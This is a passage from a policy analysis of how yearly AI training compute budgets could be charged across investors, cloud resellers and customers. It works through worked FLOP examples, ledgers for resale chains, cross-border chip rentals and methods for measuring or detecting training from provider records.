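Combining the accounts for the whole year would stop this, but it would also punish ordinary mergers between companies that had each obeyed the law. A fairer rule would let merging companies keep separate budgets for training done before they agreed on a sale or an option. Training after that date would count against one budget once the sale went through, and the regulator would subtract any excess from the next year's budget. If P obtained its option in January, P and E would be 5 × 10^26 over budget, leaving 5 × 10^26 for the following year.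 Delaying the purchase until the following January wouldn't help, because the count would still start from the option's date.

### Several cloud investors

Suppose P and Q each own 30% of C, and Q trains no models of its own. Separate budgets still work, because C is charged for all 12 × 10^26 FLOP regardless of who owns it. Proportional charging gives P 10.6 × 10^26, Q 3.6 × 10^26 and C 4.8 × 10^26. These charges add up to the right total, but C is charged for less than half of the compute it trained with. If another investor that trained no models replaced P, C could train with 25 × 10^26 FLOP. C would then be charged for 10 × 10^26 and each investor for 7.5 × 10^26.

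Full combination raises a different problem if the threshold is 25%. If all three companies had one budget, P and Q would share a limit, although they are competitors and neither controls the other. They would have to tell each other about their training plans, which a competition authority might object to. Adding C's training to each investor's account would avoid the shared limit but count C's training twice, putting P at 19 × 10^26 and Q at 12 × 10^26.

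The Affiliates Rule adds the stakes of listed owners together, so two owners with 30% each would exceed its 50% threshold. This suits export restrictions, which aim to keep chips away from any business that such owners jointly hold, but it doesn't settle which owner to charge under a compute budget. The budget's rules can mostly avoid that problem by combining companies only when one has more than half the votes in the other, or equivalent power by contract.

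The developer's use of the machines won't settle who is charged either. According to Rijo, Anthropic manages the chips it gets from different partners as "a single, fungible pool", so where a run takes place may depend on which chips are free. An investor with a small stake could therefore host most of the training.

Proportional charging would also need a reliable register of stakes, which public filings don't provide. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 financial and supply relationships, only four of which appeared by name in both sides' documents. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. A regulator could require both sides to report their stakes, but the valuation gap is a reason not to calculate a company's share from the value of its investments.

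### The cost to ordinary investment

A low threshold for combining companies would penalise ordinary investment. Without P's stake, P and C could lawfully train with a total of 17 × 10^26 FLOP, once C had cut its training to 10 × 10^26. If P's 30% stake put them under one budget, they could train with a total of only 10 × 10^26. They would lose 7 × 10^26 FLOP because of the investment, even if P never discussed training with C.

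Developers without their own chips would probably suffer most. At least one company in the FTC study saw partnerships with cloud companies as an important way for developers to get enough computing power. If investing meant losing a budget, P might put its money into its own models instead, and C might have to sell itself outright to someone who could use its technology. Amazon argues that its investment in Anthropic helps new competitors enter the market. This claim is self-serving but plausible, since Anthropic has become a serious rival to Amazon's own models.

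Industry groups add that a minority stake doesn't give the investor control. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, told the CMA that Amazon's deal left Anthropic a separate company with no commitment to do business only with Amazon. Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that hasty regulation could "strangle" AI and that a study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. But he supported publishing the findings on the deals' terms and wanted the commission to watch for large technology companies controlling AI developers.

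These objections are convincing against combining companies at 15% or 25% ownership, but much weaker when P has most of C's votes or can decide what C trains. The lack of exclusivity isn't decisive either, because P can benefit from C's model even if other cloud companies may also sell it.

For stakes that don't give control, it seems best to keep separate budgets and look at who uses the models. The clause for friendly clients does this, but circular spending could trigger it by mistake. Suppose P buys $900 million of C's shares, C spends $800 million of that on the 8 × 10^26 FLOP of rented training, and P gets the right to sell C's model to its cloud customers. The clause might then move the whole charge to P, because P's money covered the training and P may use the result, even though C chose the training and is the model's main user.

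The regulator could avoid this by ignoring money that P pays for shares at a fair price. Google, for example, bought its latest $10 billion of Anthropic stock at the same $83 a share as the public. Credits or discounts that no other investor could get would be better evidence that P was really paying for a model.

The clause also mustn't let C shed its charges. Suppose Q, which trains nothing, pays for C's order with special credits and receives a copy of the model. Moving the charge to Q would leave Q at 8 × 10^26 and C at 4 × 10^26, so C could lawfully train with 12 × 10^26 by giving away a copy. The regulator should therefore leave the charge with C whenever C directs the training and makes substantial use of the model. Q would still gain a model without using its own budget, but C would remain 2 × 10^26 over its limit.

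## Resold compute and the matching of records

Some developers rent compute from a company that itself rents the machines. That company is a customer in one contract and a provider in the other, so it is unclear how a charging rule written for two parties applies to it.

### A chain from CoreWeave to OpenAI

Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025) reports that CoreWeave, a neocloud, was to supply computing capacity to Google's cloud unit, which would resell it to OpenAI along with some of Google's own capacity. The story relies on unnamed sources, and all three companies declined to comment.

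The sources linked the deal to demand for services such as ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have used much of the capacity to run finished models. But suppose that OpenAI used the capacity for 8 × 10^26 FLOP of training in a year, as customer C does in the running example, and that CoreWeave operated the machines.

| Rule | CoreWeave (× 10^26 FLOP) | Google (× 10^26 FLOP) | OpenAI (× 10^26 FLOP) | Total charged (× 10^26 FLOP) |
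|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer rule | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Provider rule | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Double charge | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Half each, at every contract | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The first three rows assume that each rule is applied to the chain as a whole. If it were applied to each contract separately, a customer rule could charge Google for the compute it bought from CoreWeave, and a provider rule could charge Google for the compute it sold to OpenAI. Either way, Google would be charged for training that it neither chose nor ran. Charging both parties to each contract would be worse, because it would charge Google for 16 × 10^26 and bring the total to 32 × 10^26.

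CoreWeave also sells to OpenAI directly, under a five-year contract worth $11.9 billion that the companies later expanded by up to $4 billion. Its records would therefore list OpenAI's work under both OpenAI's name and Google's. To find OpenAI's total, a regulator would need to know how much of the compute Google bought from CoreWeave went to OpenAI.

An AI developer can also be a compute provider. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) reports that xAI has begun renting large amounts of capacity to Anthropic and Google. If Google added those chips to its general cloud, xAI might not be able to tell whether Google's own engineers or one of Google's customers had trained on them.

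Smaller middlemen are common too. *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) describes neoclouds that sell chip time through partner companies. An executive at one partner, World Wide Technology, gave the example of a one-year deal for 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips worth about $45 million, of which the partner might take 5%. A partner that only introduces the client needn't be part of the chain, as long as the client signs with the neocloud. If the partner buys the capacity and resells it in its own name, the neocloud may not know who the client is.

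### How charges get lost or multiplied

Suppose provider P rents the machines for the 8 × 10^26 FLOP to a reseller, M, which rents them to C. The law charges customers, and P's records list M as its customer.

If M is in a country without training budgets, the 8 × 10^26 FLOP do not count against anyone's budget. P stays at 7 × 10^26 and C at 4 × 10^26.

If M does have a budget but doesn't know who is using the machines, or won't say, only M is charged. M trains nothing itself, so it can be charged for all 8 × 10^26 and stay within its limit. C's account still shows 4 × 10^26, although C has trained with 12 × 10^26. This error is harder to notice than the first because the charges add up to the correct total of 19 × 10^26. C could do the same next month through a second reseller.

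The opposite error occurs when every company reports and the regulator adds the reports together. P and M each report supplying the same 8 × 10^26, and C reports using it. With P's and C's other training included, the register shows 35 × 10^26, nearly twice the real figure.

Reports from every link are still useful if the regulator treats them as transfers. No known proposal for AI training includes such a ledger, but the arithmetic is simple:

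charge = training run on own machines + training capacity received − training capacity passed on

| Company | Run on own machines (× 10^26 FLOP) | Received (× 10^26 FLOP) | Passed on (× 10^26 FLOP) | Charge (× 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| M | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 19 | 16 | 16 | 19 |

The transfers cancel out for any number of resellers, but only if both sides record them. If M reports passing on 8 × 10^26 and C reports receiving nothing, M's charge is 0, C's is 4 × 10^26, and nobody is charged for the order. In practice, P and M would have to record chip-hours (one chip reserved for one hour), because neither knows how many operations C performed. The regulator would convert the chip-hours into FLOP at the end of the chain.

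### Chips rented in third countries

The best evidence on renting across borders comes from Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, collects several cases:

- INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia.
- Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200 chips, a Blackwell model.
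- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia.
- At least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries.

Tan argues that INF Tech's chips were enough to fine-tune frontier models but far too few to train new ones. That may understate what they could do over a whole year. If they were B200s, each would have a top speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit format. Running at 40% of that speed for a year, they could perform roughly 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5. On the same assumptions, Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 40% of the yearly budget in the running example.

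Tan stresses that these rentals were legal and not secret. The rentals show that training can go uncharged even without a hidden reseller. If the United States were the only country with training budgets, INF Tech's training would count against nobody's budget under either a customer rule or a provider rule, because neither INF Tech nor the Indonesian data centre would have an account.

There is less evidence about concealed middlemen. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July, a White House official accused it of accessing banned Nvidia chips through an unnamed party in Thailand. That is only an accusation. A few days later, the US agency that enforces export controls began listing the countries where Chinese firms use such chips remotely, so it presumably had no complete list before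 then.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents and found that Shenzhen University had used Nvidia chips through Amazon Web Services. Amazon must have billed someone for the machines, but the public learned of the arrangement from the buyer's paperwork.

In November, shortly before the new US export rule restricted such rentals, Reuters reported that a major Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving computing capacity abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relies on three unnamed sources. If the story is right and the cloud company meant to rent the capacity out again, two contracts would separate the developers using the chips from the company running them.

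### Making the charge reach the end user

A customer rule could handle resale chains by charging the last party that chooses the workload. M chooses its tenants but not what they run, so C would be charged instead. If C lets its own clients order fine-tuning on the same chips, the clients would be charged for that work. In the CoreWeave chain, OpenAI would be charged whether it rented from CoreWeave directly or through Google.

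The regulator still has to find out who the last party is, so each reseller must pass on its customer's identity. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make foreign resellers of US cloud services identify their customers (Heim and Egan, 2023, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*). The department proposed rules for cloud companies in January 2024 (Welch, 2024, *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*), but President Trump revoked the order a year later. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House but not the Senate, would let the department regulate remote access to chips as an export. Tan expects that cloud companies would then have to check both their buyers and the end users.

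Cloud companies may not object to identity checks in general. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* notes that Microsoft had proposed them by 2023. Resellers worry specifically that a supplier who learns their customers' names could sell to those customers directly.

Account numbers would largely solve this. The regulator could give every budget holder a number, M could pass C's number to P, and P could ask the regulator whether the account was open and had enough budget left, without learning C's name. Heim and Egan suggest a related technique for providers that share customers, private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists have in common without revealing the others. A provider would learn that a customer close to a reporting threshold was also renting a lot of compute elsewhere, but would learn nothing about customers who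 rent only from other providers.

Neither method proves that the account holder is the real user. A shell company could have a genuine account number, and Tan warns that virtual private networks can hide a user's location. Government inspectors might miss such cases because the export-control agency is already struggling to check hardware shipments, according to the US Government Accountability Office.

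The regulator should also credit a transfer only after the next party has accepted it. Otherwise M could clear its account by naming any company it liked. M would remain responsible for the 8 × 10^26 until C confirmed that it had received the machines. C might delay because confirming raises its own total, so M should get the confirmation before giving C access. A friendly client with spare budget could still accept hours that C was going to use. To catch that, the regulator would have to check who directed the work.

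Some hours will remain that no one accepts. Charging them to M would let C use M's unused budget. It seems better to give resellers no budget for capacity they rent out, and to return unaccepted hours to P through the fallback charge. P can stop supplying M, and it would have a strong reason to ask for account numbers early. The drawback is that P might stop dealing with small resellers, including honest ones that serve start-ups.

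### What a cloud company can measure

Once C has accepted the hours, the regulator needs to know what C did with them. P knows which machines ran and for how long, but often doesn't know what they were used for. C does, but has a reason to understate its training. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that P can often tell whether C was training and how much computing it used without reading C's code or data.

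They drew on conversations with cloud companies and on published privacy policies to work out which records already exist:

| Record | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | Yes | Often |
| Chips reserved and hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
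| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

The number of chip-hours is the most reliable record, while the customer's identity is among the least reliable. This is awkward for a compute budget, because tracing compute through a chain of resellers depends on knowing who each customer is.

Heim and colleagues describe two ways to turn these records into a number of operations. The theoretical method estimates it from the number of chips, the hours and an assumed rate of use, so it needs little more than an invoice. The empirical method uses measurements from the machines, such as counters in each chip that record how many instructions it has carried out. Power readings can help, but engineers would have to calibrate them for each type of chip because power doesn't rise in proportion to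 the work done.

Heim and colleagues suggest that customers declare what each large job is for and that providers check the declarations with automatic classifiers, so that training can be separated from other work. Their review cites a classifier that distinguished AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. But researchers mostly produced the data for such studies by running the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

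Looking inside customers' jobs would settle more cases, but it could cause legal trouble in the United States. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, warns that courts may treat a cloud company as a government agent if it has no purpose of its own in monitoring customers' data. Chip-hours and power readings should be safer, because cloud companies already collect them for billing and maintenance.

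### Training divided among several providers

C may also divide its training among several providers. Under a per-run threshold, this could hide the training of an entire model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic analysis from RAND, a US research organisation. In that analysis, the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the language model BLOOM could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also predicts that divided runs will be hard to detect unless providers share information.

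A yearly budget would count the 58 jobs together anyway, as long as every provider reported them under the same account number.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to pool the reports. Each provider compares a customer's job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between machines. It classifies a job that reaches all three as training, and one that reaches only some as potential training. The threshold for total operations would be about 10^24, a hundredth of the level at which a whole run becomes reportable, so that the pieces of a divided run still reach it. The provider then reports the job to a central body under an anonymous customer identifier. That body adds up jobs that follow one another, and jobs that run side by side and exchange a lot of data. If the sum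 is too high, the body flags the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible, but they support this only by argument and haven't tried the method on real records. They assume that providers check identities and report to the central body, and that a developer wants to finish its model within about 18 months. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, though they say the exact number isn't important. The method fails if the parts of a run can train with almost no communication between them.

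A budget would avoid that failure, because the regulator could add up all of a customer's training regardless of how the jobs communicate. But the method would have to produce an amount to subtract from the budget, not just a flag showing inspectors where to look. Jobs below all three thresholds are never included in the central count, although enough of them could use up a good part of a yearly budget, so the minimum for reporting should apply to a customer's yearly total with each provider. The calculation also depends on a consistent customer identifier. If C appears as M at one provider and under its own name at another, the sum will be wrong even if the rest of the method works.

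### Two counts of the same order

To see how much that number can vary, suppose that C rents H100 chips and that each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed:

- 8 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^12 chip-seconds
- 2 × 10^12 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 556 million chip-hours
- 556 million ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 63,000 chips

P's invoices show 556 million chip-hours, and C agrees. But P assumes that the chips ran at 40% of top speed, and C says 30%.

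| Assumed share of top speed | C's order (× 10^26 FLOP) | C's total, with its own chips (× 10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 10 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 |
| 100% | 20 | 24 |

C's figure for the order is a quarter lower than P's, and the difference decides whether C has broken the law.

C should be charged for the gap until it can prove the lower figure, because it wrote the code that determines how hard the chips work and it has the training logs. P should be responsible for the number of hours, because it produced the invoices. Splitting the difference would be a mistake, because C could claim 20% utilization instead of 30%. That would put the order at 4 × 10^26 and the midpoint at 6 × 10^26, the same total that C's 30% claim would give if it were accepted in full.

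A fixed assumption of 40% would instead undercharge skilled developers. One that reached 50% would perform about 10 × 10^26 FLOP in the same hours and have no reason to dispute a charge for 8 × 10^26. Withholding at full top speed and refunding the difference, as described earlier, would avoid this. But C's remaining 6 × 10^26 would then run out after about 30% of the order, in April if the work began in January, so refunds would have to come every month or so. That isn't an unusual burden, since US companies that use the November export rule's exemption for shipping chips to certain countries must already file monthly reports, as Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

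Sometimes the two sides' figures will differ even though both are correct. Suppose C trained a model with 2 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches C's claim. But the chips may have performed 8 × 10^26 FLOP, because the formula leaves out failed runs and the calculations that chips commonly repeat to save memory in large-scale training. A budget limits all the operations used for training, so the charge should be based on the chips' own counters where they exist, and C should be charged for the full 8 × 10^26 FLOP.

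### Idle chips and mixed workloads

A customer may also leave reserved chips idle or use them partly for work other than training. Suppose that of C's 556 million chip-hours, the chips were idle for 56 million and were used to answer users' questions for 100 million, and that they ran at 40% of top speed for the remaining 400 million.

| Use of the chips | Chip-hours (millions) | If counted as training (× 10^26 FLOP) | Best evidence |
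|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 56 | 0.8 | P's power readings |
| Answering users' questions | 100 | 1.4 | C's declaration, which P can check |
| Training | 400 | 5.8 | C's logs and the chips' counters |
| Total | 556 | 8.0 | P's invoices |

Idle hours shouldn't be charged to anyone, because no training took place. P can subtract them without C's help, since a working chip draws much more power than an idle one. If C instead lent its spare hours to another developer, the chips would be busy, and the hours would stay on C's account unless the other developer accepted them.

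The 100 million hours that C declared as answering questions matter more. If the declaration is true, C is charged for 5.8 × 10^26 and its total is 9.8 × 10^26, just within the limit. If C was training during those hours, its total is 11.2 × 10^26, which is over the limit.

Recent work suggests that P or an inspector could often tell. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the repeating rhythm of training in a building's power use. In simulations, their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in data centres declared to be running finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second. Only one of the eight disguises they tested worked. In its strongest form, it hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87%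 of such runs.

In small experiments, a disguised run also needed 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. At those rates, C would have to rent between 193 million and 367 million chip-hours to hide training that would normally take 100 million. These results come from simulated power data and small models, and a meter for the whole building may work less well when training and ordinary use run there at the same time. The method also detects only that training took place, so someone would still have to count the operations.

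If C switches the same chips between training and answering questions, P's records may not separate the two. C should then either keep a log with exact times or accept a training charge for the whole period.

C doesn't have to account for every hour. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre keep a register of what its chips did and then show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. They were considering limits on single training runs, but the same test works for a yearly total. At 40% of top speed, each 10^26 FLOP of unused budget allows for about 69 million unexplained chip-hours. With a total of 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP, C could leave only about 17 million of its 100 million hours unexplained. A customer that had used half its budget could leave almost 350 million unexplained, so inspectors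 could largely ignore it and concentrate on the few companies close to their limits.
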